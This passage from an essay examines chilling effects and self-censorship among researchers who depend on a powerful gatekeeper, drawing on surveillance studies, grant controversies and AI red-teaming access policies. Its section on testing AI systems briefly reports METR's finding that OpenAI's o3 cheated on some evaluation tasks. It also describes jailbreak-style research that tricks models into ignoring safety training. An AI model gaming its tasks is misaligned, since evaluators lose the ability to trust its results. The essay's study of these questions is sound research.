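Suppose the mid-sized company is considering a project that the promise covers. The project is worth 10 units to the company, and access to the gatekeeper's models is worth 500. Because the project looks a little like frontier training, the company estimates a 3% chance that the gatekeeper will wrongly treat it as forbidden. The expected loss is 15 units, more than the gain, so the company drops the project. It would break even at a 2% chance of error, and at 1% the expected loss would be only 5 units, so it would go ahead.

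This is the same multiplication as in Skinner's footnote formula, but it doesn't require the gatekeeper to resent anybody. Honest mistakes are enough.

Counting the gatekeeper's mistakes understates the damage. Imagine 1,000 permitted projects whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 50 units, each with a 3% risk of error. The 300 projects worth less than 15 units never start. Of the 700 that go ahead, the gatekeeper wrongly penalises about 21. An auditor who checked every decision would find those 21 errors and might approve of the gatekeeper's 97% accuracy, but would miss the 300 abandoned projects because they were never submitted for a decision.

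If the error rate fell to 1%, only the 100 projects worth less than 5 units would disappear. A milder penalty would help more. If a company that made an honest mistake lost access for a few weeks, at a cost of 50 units, only about 30 projects would disappear, even at the original 3% error rate. The gatekeeper could keep the full penalty for people who deliberately trained a forbidden model, provided that companies trusted it to tell the difference.

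### Is caution the point?

A defender of the gatekeeper can reply that it is meant to make companies cautious, so it is working if they stay well away from anything resembling frontier training.

This is a good reply for dangerous training. Suppose a training run just inside the permitted limit is worth 10 units to its developer but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that does a million units of harm to everyone else. The expected harm to others is 100 units. A developer who considers only its own interests will go ahead unless something frightens it. If it is deterred, the world is 90 units better off on average, so some over-deterrence is useful here even though the run was permitted.

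Fear has the opposite effect on criticism. Suppose an article exposing a flaw in the gatekeeper's safety report would cause no deaths and would be worth 10 units to its author and 200 to everyone who relies on the report. If the author drops it because of an expected loss of 15 units, the world loses 210 units. Fear improved the developer's decision because the developer had too little reason to worry about the harm to others, but it made the author's decision worse because the author already had too little reason to consider the benefits to others.

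Like criticism, most lawful research endangers nobody and mostly benefits people other than those who do it. A defender of the gatekeeper could say that researchers should be nervous about the exceptions, such as a method for training powerful models on far fewer chips. But the amount of chill depends on how closely a project resembles forbidden work and how much the researchers have to lose, and neither is a good measure of danger. Someone who tests whether a model would help attack a power grid must send it the same requests an attacker would, so a gatekeeper would be especially likely to mistake the test for misuse, even though it makes everybody safer. A careful laboratory with forty staff is also easier to frighten than a reckless one with nothing to lose, because its staff could lose their jobs.

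The reply therefore justifies caution about training near the limit, but not a system of control in which the same caution spreads to safety tests, ordinary experiments and complaints.

### Conformity instead of fear

Schauer's theory treats people as calculating the risk of a penalty. Penney (2022) considers such theories too narrow and empirically weak in *Understanding Chilling Effects*. In his account, people who are unsure how to act look for the social norm that applies to their situation and follow it. Sometimes this means keeping quiet, but more often it means speaking and acting more conventionally. Kaminski and Witnov (2015) also draw on social psychology in *The Conforming Effect* to argue that surveillance makes people conform.

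Suppose the university researcher wants to study how the gatekeeper allocates computing time but doesn't know whether it would object. If Schauer is right, the researcher may abandon the study. If Penney is right, the researcher will probably look at what colleagues are working on, choose something similar, and include the respectful paragraph about the gatekeeper's safety record that everybody else seems to include. In that case the researcher publishes as many papers as before, so counting papers would not reveal the chilling effect.

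The two accounts also suggest different remedies. Smaller penalties and fewer mistakes should reduce fear, but they may do little to change an established norm. Changing a norm takes visible exceptions, such as several senior researchers who criticise the gatekeeper openly and remain respected. On the fear account, the important thing is whether those researchers keep their access.

The conformity account can predict behaviour only if someone can establish beforehand which norm a person will follow, because people belong to several groups with different norms. Academics, for example, often admire colleagues who stand up to the powerful, and a researcher who conformed to that norm would criticise the gatekeeper more. Conformity may also often grow out of earlier fear. If a department avoids a topic because a former colleague lost access over it ten years ago, that penalty still affects a new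 member who avoids the topic merely to fit in.

### Measuring what people didn't do

To measure a chilling effect, a researcher has to know what people would have said or done without it. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, quoted in *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), points out that accepting people's own word would let anyone claim to have been chilled, but that hard evidence is often impossible to produce. Schauer himself thought his assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Bedi, a more recent sceptic, complains that lawyers now regard the chilling effect as self-evident.

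American courts have mostly been sceptical too. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the US Army's collection of information about civilians because a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm or threat. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it dismissed a challenge to surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) and described the plaintiffs' injuries as self-inflicted. That reasoning resembles the objection Skinner tried to answer by comparing dependence with coercion. Courts have a reason to be stricter than philosophers, because almost anyone could sue over almost anything if fear alone were enough.

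Surveys are the easiest way to ask about self-censorship, but they can overstate or understate it. In 2013 the writers' organisation PEN America found that 28% of the writers who answered its survey had curtailed or avoided some online activities for fear of surveillance. Writers who worried about surveillance were presumably more likely to answer. Penney also cites a large body of research in which people express more concern about privacy than they show in their behaviour. But someone who is really frightened may not admit it to a pollster.

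For these reasons the most useful studies observe behaviour, preferably before and after a sudden change. The best-known change came on 6 June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

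Penney used this event to study whether people became less willing to read about terrorism. He took keywords such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack" from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used for monitoring social media, and found the 48 matching articles in the English Wikipedia. He then counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled 81 million. To check that the topics were sensitive, he asked 415 internet users to rate them. When asked whether they would avoid such a topic if they knew the government was watching, they gave an average answer of 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which does not indicate a strong tendency to avoid it.

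Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the disclosures. Because views might have been falling anyway, Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the two lines at that point. He did the same for several groups of articles on topics that should not have worried readers.

| Articles | Estimated immediate fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
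|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Over 30% | Yes |
| The same without the article on Hamas | Just under 25% | Yes |
| The 30 most sensitive | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security | 19%, or 7% after a statistical correction | No |
| Infrastructure | 2% | No |
| The whole English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

The fall for the whole English Wikipedia can't be due to fear of reading about terrorism, and subtracting it leaves a fall of about 10 percentage points for the terrorism articles. Comparing the most sensitive articles with those on domestic security leaves only 7 points, while comparing them with infrastructure leaves 24. Penney points out that the fall was statistically significant for terrorism and not for security, but a significant fall of 26% and a non-significant one of 19% may not differ significantly. Applying the statistical correction to both groups strengthens his case considerably,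 since it leaves a fall of 25% for terrorism against 7% for security, a gap of 18 points.

His evidence for a *lasting* effect is weaker. With all 48 articles included, the trend after June 2013 didn't differ significantly from the trend before. It turned downwards only when he removed the article on Hamas, which had drawn many more readers during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Removing that article was reasonable, but the finding is fragile because it depends on doing so.

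The shift to mobile phones could also explain some of the later decline. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praises the study's diligence but points out that it counted only desktop views while readers were moving to mobile devices. Penney's figures for the whole English Wikipedia covered all platforms, so some of the difference between growing overall readership and shrinking readership of terrorism articles may reflect the devices people used. This objection weakens the long-term result more than the immediate one, because a gradual move to phones would not produce a sudden drop in a single month.

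The figures also don't show how many people changed their behaviour, since one person can view a page many times. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the opening chapter of his later book on the subject, Penney writes of tens of millions of people, perhaps more, being chilled, but the data can't support a number like that. They do make it fairly likely that publicity about surveillance put some readers off for a while, even though Penney knew of no evidence that anyone had got into trouble for reading Wikipedia.

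### Google searches

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Marthews and Tucker looked for the same effect in Google searches. They followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Some terms came from the Department of Homeland Security's list, some were potentially embarrassing for other reasons, and some were among Google's 50 top searches of the year. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government or with a friend.

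Google reports search volume as an index from 0 to 100, and the average in this sample was about 13. After the disclosures, search volume for terms with an above-average risk of getting the user in trouble with the government fell by about 2 points relative to other terms. The fall was 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker describe the overall effect as roughly 10%. Searches for terms likely to cause trouble with a friend fell slightly outside the United States but did not change significantly within it, as one would expect if Americans were worried about their government in particular.

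Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for 2012, as if the disclosures had happened in June of that year, and found no effect, so an ordinary summer dip is unlikely to explain the fall. People switching to more private search engines could explain only a little of it, because DuckDuckGo, the best known, had 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

Another of their checks, meant to rule out an effect of news coverage, is weaker than it looks. They controlled for the weekly number of stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country, and their estimates didn't change at all. But that number is the same for every search term in a given country and week, so it couldn't have explained why some terms fell more than others.

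The neutral terms may also have skewed the result, because they included Google's top searches of 2013, some of which may have surged in the second half of that year. Sensitive terms would then have fallen *relative* to them even if no one was afraid. The test for 2012 would not detect this problem if the terms only became popular a year later. However, the top searches made up less than a fifth of the sample, so they probably don't account for the whole result.

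The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In a summary published on the Lawfare website in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker put the fall in the United States at about 5%. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), on the statistics blog StatsChat, described the change at that stage as small but definite, and confined to the United States. It called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". The effect seems modest, somewhere between 5% and 10%, and its direction is more certain than its size.

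### Experiments, null results and legal boundaries

Studies of the Snowden disclosures lack a comparison group of people who hadn't heard the news, because everybody heard it at about the same time. Researchers can solve this problem with experiments in which they choose who gets reminded of surveillance.

In 2016, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff ran one of the best-known experiments on chilling effects. Motherboard reported that 255 people, chosen to resemble the US population, answered an online questionnaire in which different groups saw different messages about government surveillance. All of them then read a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State and said how they would respond.

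The results depended on what people thought of surveillance. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, supporters became more willing to speak when they thought most people agreed with them and less willing when they thought they were in the minority. People who merely tolerated surveillance showed a similar but weaker pattern. Opponents didn't follow this pattern.

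These results fit Penney's theory better than Schauer's, because commenting on airstrikes carried no obvious legal risk and the surveillance notice made some people speak more. The results also cast doubt on the idea that dependents who approve of a gatekeeper will feel free to disagree with it. But dividing the experiment's 255 participants by whether they saw the notice and by three attitudes leaves an average of about 42 per group, which is not many for such a complicated pattern. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do.

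A more recent experiment by Festic, Buchi and colleagues followed a representative sample of people over time to study "dataveillance", the automated collection and analysis of people's online data. Greater exposure made individuals less comfortable sharing opinions, looking for information and disclosing things about themselves. But people with more total exposure were not reliably less comfortable than people with less.

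One explanation is that reminders of surveillance have an effect that soon fades. Another is that people differ so much in how comfortable they already are that comparisons between them hide a small effect. Which explanation is right matters for a gatekeeper, because its presence would be permanent rather than an occasional reminder. Discomfort also differs from silence, since many people speak while feeling uncomfortable.

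The evidence on who is most affected is inconsistent. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), Penney surveyed Americans about hypothetical situations to compare the effects of surveillance with those of legal threats. His Slate article on the results, *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017), reported stronger effects among women and younger people. Festic and colleagues found that women were less comfortable overall, but did not find that surveillance affected them more than men. Older people in their sample were also less comfortable than younger people. There is therefore little basis yet for predicting which researchers would self-censor first.

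Some studies have found little or no chilling effect. Hermstrüwer and Dickert, whose experiment Penney cites as evidence against his own view, found that the risk of having embarrassing behaviour exposed online did not make people behave more conventionally. When Google began combining its users' information across services in March 2012, searches on sensitive topics fell only slightly and soon recovered. People may have cared less because the case involved a company and not a government, but it also shows that they can get used to a powerful organisation knowing a lot about them.

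Evidence about legal penalties comes closer to Schauer's original theory. In *Measuring the Chilling Effect* (2015), Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Dorf examined American states that restricted late-term abortions. The restrictions also reduced legal abortions in roughly the month *before* the forbidden period. The theory predicts this if doctors fear that someone will dispute their estimate of how advanced a pregnancy is. Some patients may have had abortions earlier to be safe, but that would also be a change in lawful conduct caused by the prohibition. The result is especially relevant to the company with the 3% risk of error because doctors, like the company, depend on a licence and have far more to lose from one mistake than they gain from one procedure.

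In their research review *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker conclude that the debate can move on from whether a chilling effect exists to what to do about it. Their own study is among their main evidence. Still, their conclusion seems right if it means only that publicity about surveillance changes some people's behaviour. It remains uncertain how large the effect is, how long it lasts and whether it works through fear or conformity.

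### From surveillance to a gatekeeper that seldom acts

Nearly all this evidence concerns surveillance or legal threats. A benevolent gatekeeper that has interfered twice in ten years is a different kind of power, so the evidence applies to it better in some respects than in others.

The NSA resembles the gatekeeper in one important way, since ordinary people who read about terrorism had seen nobody punished for it. The studies of Wikipedia and Google suggest that people react to mass surveillance, despite a common argument, discussed in Marthews and Tucker's review, that it shouldn't worry them much. According to that argument, a driver may panic on seeing a police car because the officer might be interested in that driver, whereas mass surveillance signals no interest in anyone in particular. The gatekeeper would be more like the police car, because it would know its dependents by name,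 and a critic would have good reason to think it had noticed the criticism.

Dependents also have much more to lose than people who use a search engine. An expert who relies on the gatekeeper's models could lose a career, while a person who reads about dirty bombs has little to fear beyond ending up on a list. On the other hand, people lose almost nothing by skipping a Wikipedia article, so a vague unease might put them off. Abandoning a research project can mean throwing away years of work, and people might put up with a good deal of unease before doing that. A 10% fall in searches therefore can't be converted into a percentage of research projects abandoned.

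Another problem, which Marthews and Tucker stress, is that they measured the effect of surveillance becoming widely known, not of surveillance itself. The NSA had been collecting data from Google since 2009, and people who didn't know about it had no reason to change what they searched for. Pettit would say they were already subject to unchecked power, but no study of behaviour could have detected this. Researchers who grew up under a gatekeeper would never experience a sudden shock like the disclosures, so their self-censorship might be too constant to show up as a change in behaviour.

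The most serious gap in the evidence is about why people hold back. Republican theorists claim that being at someone's mercy is a cause. But surveillance and legal threats also raise the perceived chance of punishment, which alone could explain their effects. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that varied how much discretion a powerful person had, or how much others depended on that person, while keeping the chance of punishment the same. There appear to be no such experiments on self-censorship or flattery.

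The closest evidence comes from experiments on trust. They provide some evidence that it matters to people whether their fate depends on someone's will, but they conflict on the direction of the effect. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004), Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser found that people demanded better odds before taking a gamble when another person would decide the outcome than when chance would, although the possible payoffs were the same. In *Betrayal Aversion versus Principled Trustfulness* (2012), Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found the opposite tendency, with people readier to trust a person than to accept an equivalent lottery. Neither experiment gave people a chance to criticise or flatter the person deciding.

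A similar method could test the republican claim. Participants would write comments on the work of an overseer who could cancel their payment for any reason or none. The experimenters would record how often overseers cancelled payments to critics and to flatterers. A second group would write comments under the same conditions, except that a lottery would cancel payments to critics and flatterers at the recorded rates. Both groups would know the rates, so critics would face the same risk in each group.

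If both groups were equally critical, the odds of punishment would be enough to explain why people hold back, and Skinner's formula would predict their behaviour well. If people held back more under the overseer, the overseer's discretion itself would be the cause. A gatekeeper would then have to give up some of its power to restore frank criticism, because proving that it rarely punished critics would not be enough.

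## Researchers who need a gatekeeper's permission

Many researchers already need the tolerance of a funder, a government or a company that could end their work. Social scientists have asked several groups of them how they respond, but nobody has isolated the effect of depending on someone else's discretion.

The answers describe different kinds of conduct that are often grouped together as "self-censorship". A nervous researcher might avoid a topic, study it but soften the findings, or reach a damaging result and not publish it. If researchers avoid a topic, nobody learns anything about it. An unpublished result can at least reach colleagues privately, and may come out later. Softened findings may do the most harm, because readers rely on them without knowing that anything is missing. Many researchers also take the milder step of continuing the same work under a blander name.

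### Grantees on a list

In July 2003 the Republican congressman Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That October a congressional staff member, apparently by mistake, sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants to 157 researchers, most of whom studied sex, drug use or related HIV risks. A conservative lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended every one and withdrew no money.

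For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers two or three years later, then surveyed all 162 whose grants had been attacked. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now kept words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" out of the titles and abstracts of their applications. One replaced "sex workers" with "women at risk". Fewer changed the research itself, with 7% reframing studies to make them less sensitive and 17% dropping studies or choosing not to renew them. Four people changed their careers, including one who moved abroad and one who left academic research.

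Kempner counts all of this as self-censorship. If the term covers only withheld work, the relabelled studies don't qualify and the best figure is probably the 17%, which is still a lot given that nobody lost a grant in the controversy.

Dependence also limited what the researchers could do about it. A quarter said they were now more likely to look for money elsewhere, but 74 of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again. Interviewees said only federal grants could support projects on the scale they wanted. Although 55% thought the NIH had become less willing to fund research on sexual behaviour, only 34% thought their own chances had suffered. Kempner attributes this difference to the researchers' confidence in the way they had disguised their work.

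Those disguises made oversight harder because a keyword search no longer showed how much sexuality research the NIH was funding. An AI gatekeeper that screened project descriptions for alarming terms could have the same effect. Researchers would describe harmless projects blandly, and dangerous ones would be harder to find among them.

The study has no comparison group and relies on people's memories, so Kempner does not claim to have shown that the controversy caused the changes. The sample could also be skewed in either direction. Three people declined to take part because they feared a subpoena, while eight were enthusiastic. About 10% of respondents said they felt pride at seeing their names on the list, but even defiant respondents reported some self-censorship.

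### When grants really disappear

According to Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, the NIH and the National Science Foundation cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants in 2025 that they had already awarded. The losses extended well beyond politically sensitive subjects. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* that nearly a fifth of physical scientists had lost federal funding since early 2025.

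SciOPS, which surveys academic scientists, found that 55% had edited keywords in research proposals. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* reports that almost half had reframed research topics, more than a third had abandoned plans for research, and 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public. Most, however, had not changed their efforts to get federal money. Ground News' *We Asked US Researchers* puts the sample at 280 scientists from 131 universities, which is fairly small.

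The share of scientists in the SciOPS survey who changed their wording is close to Kempner's, but the share who gave up research is about twice as high. Perhaps a scare is enough to make people edit a title, but they give up a project only after seeing colleagues lose grants. The comparison is rough, because Kempner surveyed people whom a lobbying group had singled out, while SciOPS surveyed scientists in general.

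In autumn 2025, Ithaka S+R asked a larger group about state laws that restrict how universities teach subjects such as race and gender. Of 4,003 respondents, 20% said they had avoided research topics because of state laws or policies. In states with restrictive laws, 29% said this and 48% said the laws limited their academic freedom, so many people evidently felt constrained without changing what they studied.

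Only about 3% of the people Ithaka S+R contacted took part, and those with a grievance were presumably more likely to reply, so the percentages may be too high. The differences between fields are more informative. Compared with social scientists, researchers in education had more than twice the odds of avoiding a topic, while mathematicians had little more than a third of the odds. Respondents therefore seem to have been reacting to what the laws covered, and not just expressing general gloom.

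Some researchers spoke out despite the fear. WBHM's *Top scientists warn that Trump policies are causing a 'climate of fear'* describes an open letter in which leading scientists attacked the government's cuts. Someone can sign such a letter and still edit the keywords in their next proposal, so open protest and private caution may often occur in the same department.

### Scholars who need a visa

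Foreign scholars of China depend on a government that controls visas, archives and often the safety of the people they interview. Greitens and Truex (2019), in *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, invited 1,967 social scientists based outside mainland China to take a survey, and 562 completed it. Over the previous ten years, Chinese authorities had "invited to tea" about 9% of respondents, meaning that officials questioned them about their work. About 5% had struggled to get a visa, and 2% believed that China had banned them.

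Far more had adapted their research than had been through any of this. The results resemble those from American grantees.

| Survey | Changed the wording | Changed the focus | Dropped research or plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner: 82 NIH grantees | 51% | 7% | 17% |
| Greitens and Truex: 562 China scholars | 49% | 24% | 16% |
| SciOPS: 280 US scientists | 55% | Almost half | More than a third |

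The rows cover different questions and time periods, so only large differences between them mean much. Even so, about half of each group changed their wording.

Uncertainty seems to cause much of the self-censorship in China. Two-thirds of the scholars thought their research was sensitive, although 68% had never received any direct sign of this. Officials warned scholars' colleagues (12%) slightly more often than the scholars themselves (9%). Many respondents said they held back mainly to protect Chinese colleagues and interviewees, who would suffer most from a mistake. The head of an AI laboratory with forty staff might likewise be willing to take a personal risk but keep quiet to protect the staff.

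Greitens and Truex also suggest that a temporary visa problem may constrain a scholar more than a permanent ban. A banned scholar may feel there is nothing left to lose, while one whose visa was delayed still hopes to get the next one. If so, a gatekeeper that wanted to silence critics would do better to suspend them for a month than to expel them. This complicates the case for using milder penalties to reduce the fear of making honest mistakes.

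The survey's evidence on softened findings consists mostly of respondents' stated principles. Those who discussed the matter uniformly condemned changing a scholarly conclusion to please the Chinese authorities, but disagreed about whether it was acceptable to stay out of newspapers and public debates. Greitens and Truex could not measure how often scholars did either, and few people would admit to changing their conclusions. One respondent pointed out that plenty of published work is very critical of China, but that nobody can know how many pieces scholars never submitted.

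The scholars also worried more about tenure and funding than about pressure from China. Only 20% rated that pressure very important for research and publications, compared with 41% for tenure and promotion and 35% for funding. Colleagues can also apply pressure. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a review of censorship within science, cites a survey in which peers had pressured 34% of US faculty to avoid controversial research. Researchers would therefore censor themselves a good deal even without a gatekeeper, so the relevant question is how much self-censorship a gatekeeper would add.

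The figures for China may now be too low. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (2026) reports that scholars' access to the country has shrunk significantly in recent years.

### Scientists under investigation

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage, but much of it concerned university scientists of Chinese origin who had not disclosed links with Chinese institutions on grant applications. Investigators openly pursued about 150 academics, and prosecutors charged about two dozen. One was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

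*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them.

Their reasons fit Schauer's theory of deterrence by mistake well. Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. About two-thirds worried that working with Chinese researchers would put them under suspicion. These scientists were avoiding a source of money, not a topic, though anyone whose research needs a large grant may end up avoiding both.

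Xie and colleagues surveyed a convenience sample, made up of people they could reach rather than a random selection. They warn that the results could exaggerate the harm because of who replied and because respondents may have given the answers they thought they ought to give. Hostility towards Asian Americans during the pandemic also contributed to the fear, and 83% of respondents had been insulted outside work in the year before the survey.

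Career data give the survey some support. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a research brief from Stanford, reports that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the Initiative began. But departures had been rising for years, partly because China was offering money and prestige, so the Initiative can't explain the whole increase.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences after the NIH began its investigations. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Two also had their NIH funding suspended for several years. A fall in publications therefore reflects both fear and actual interference, and a count of papers can't separate them.

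### Licences for anthrax and Ebola

Anyone in the United States who wants to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, needs the government's permission. The rules began in 1997 and became much stricter after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001. Laboratories must register and submit to inspections, and staff must pass security checks. This system is a fairly close model for licensing dangerous AI research, and it has not had the effects one might fear.

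Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. Morse (2015) summarises their results in *Pathogen Security*. The number of papers published each year rose markedly, new scientists entered the field, and more institutions took part. But many of the newcomers soon left, and international collaboration on anthrax declined. The clearest problem was cost, which Dias and colleagues measured by counting papers per million dollars of funding. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a comparison.

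| Subject of research | Papers per $1m before 2002 | Papers per $1m after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Dividing by the increase for *Klebsiella* leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the nature of the research or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Governments also spent far more on these subjects after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend some of it less productively.

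The same large increase in funding makes it hard to tell how the rules affected the number of papers, because research might have grown even faster without them. Still, the results count against any simple claim that researchers abandon a subject once they need permission to study it. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, although many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

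Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, so he is not a neutral judge. But the history he describes includes open criticism that had some effect. Scientists complained that the rules treated mild and deadly agents alike, a federal advisory board agreed in 2009, and in 2010 the president ordered stricter treatment for only the most dangerous agents. Officials review the list at least every two years and take comments from scientists. Applicants can read the criteria, and officials must base any refusal on them.

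None of this applies to the global gatekeeper, which could change its criteria overnight. The select agent programme is therefore better evidence of how a gatekeeper subject to checks might work. It suggests that researchers can live with strict licensing if the rules are public and someone pays for compliance. Nobody seems to have studied whether these researchers soften their findings about the regulator.

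### Testing other people's AI systems

Independent researchers who look for flaws in commercial AI models need accounts with the companies they might embarrass. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Companies' terms of service commonly banned the methods this research requires, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. A company could close a researcher's account for using them, often without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.

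Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended people doing public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly cut off an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Meta and Anthropic promised not to take legal action over some security research, but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

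Out of caution, some researchers waited to see what happened to the first people who tried a method. Some studied milder problems, such as harmful text instead of harmful images. Others were unsure whether they could publish their findings and shared them only with a few close contacts. Access to research programmes seemed to depend partly on knowing someone at the company, which would give researchers a reason to stay friendly with it.

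These observations came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so there are no percentages to compare with those for grantees or China scholars. The discussions also left out people whom the rules had deterred from starting. Researchers' choice of models is better evidence. Much of the work concentrated on OpenAI's models, whose rules were often laxly enforced, and on Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and test on their own computer without risking an account.

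Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue anyone who tested their systems in good faith and reported flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, they would also promise not to close these testers' accounts, and would provide independent review of applications and a transparent appeal. The company would not be the only judge of good faith.

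The situation has since changed unevenly. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI researchers from the ban on bypassing technical protections, partly because it thought their difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from the ban. In 2025 Longpre and many other researchers proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems and a shared system for sending them to every affected developer. These reforms make it easier to report a flaw, but most leave the company in control of the researcher's account.

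Evaluators who depend on companies do publish criticism. METR, a non-profit that tests models with their developers' cooperation, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated on some of its tasks. But in its report on GPT-5 later that year, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because METR had received confidential information. Such approval could obviously soften findings, even if no one avoids a topic or withholds a report. METR's disclosure at least let readers take that possibility into account.

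### OpenAI's leaving terms

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some made up most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares.

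OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. If that is true, the case illustrates the republican argument well, because a power that OpenAI never used could still keep people silent. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises within days of the report.

The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes an open letter from the following month, in which former employees warned that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report something illegal, but many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no illegal activity.

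California partly filled that gap in September 2025 with SB 53. The law forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who assess serious risks if those employees report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain managers. It doesn't protect an employee who takes the same concern to a newspaper, or an outside researcher who loses an account.

### Who signs an open letter?

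On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to create ways of slowing AI development. A copy of the signatures (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. This looks like strong evidence against the idea that people who depend on a powerful organisation keep quiet.

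However, the signatories took little risk with their employers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI also endorsed the aim as a company. The statement didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity, but others may have doubted that their bosses' approval would last.

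The signatories also had to consider the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the Trump administration as taking on an "unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper" that spring. Nolan calls the statement's wording careful and slightly vague, and suggests this may reflect the regulatory environment. If so, the wording is a rare visible example of people softening a message, though a text that has to satisfy a thousand people at competing companies would probably be vague anyway.

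An earlier letter is better evidence of independence. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar demands, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take its place. The employees were opposing both a contract their employers might want and a government that had shown it would punish refusal.

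### What protected the critics

Large numbers made the military letter safer to sign. If the two companies could have dismissed at most 20 of the thousand signatories without serious harm to themselves, each signatory faced a risk of about 2%. With only 40 signatories, the risk would have been 50%. But this protection depended on the companies' need for their staff. A gatekeeper could quickly close a thousand outside researchers' accounts with little loss to itself, so large numbers would protect them much less. Large numbers would still give some protection to its own engineers, whom it could not easily replace.

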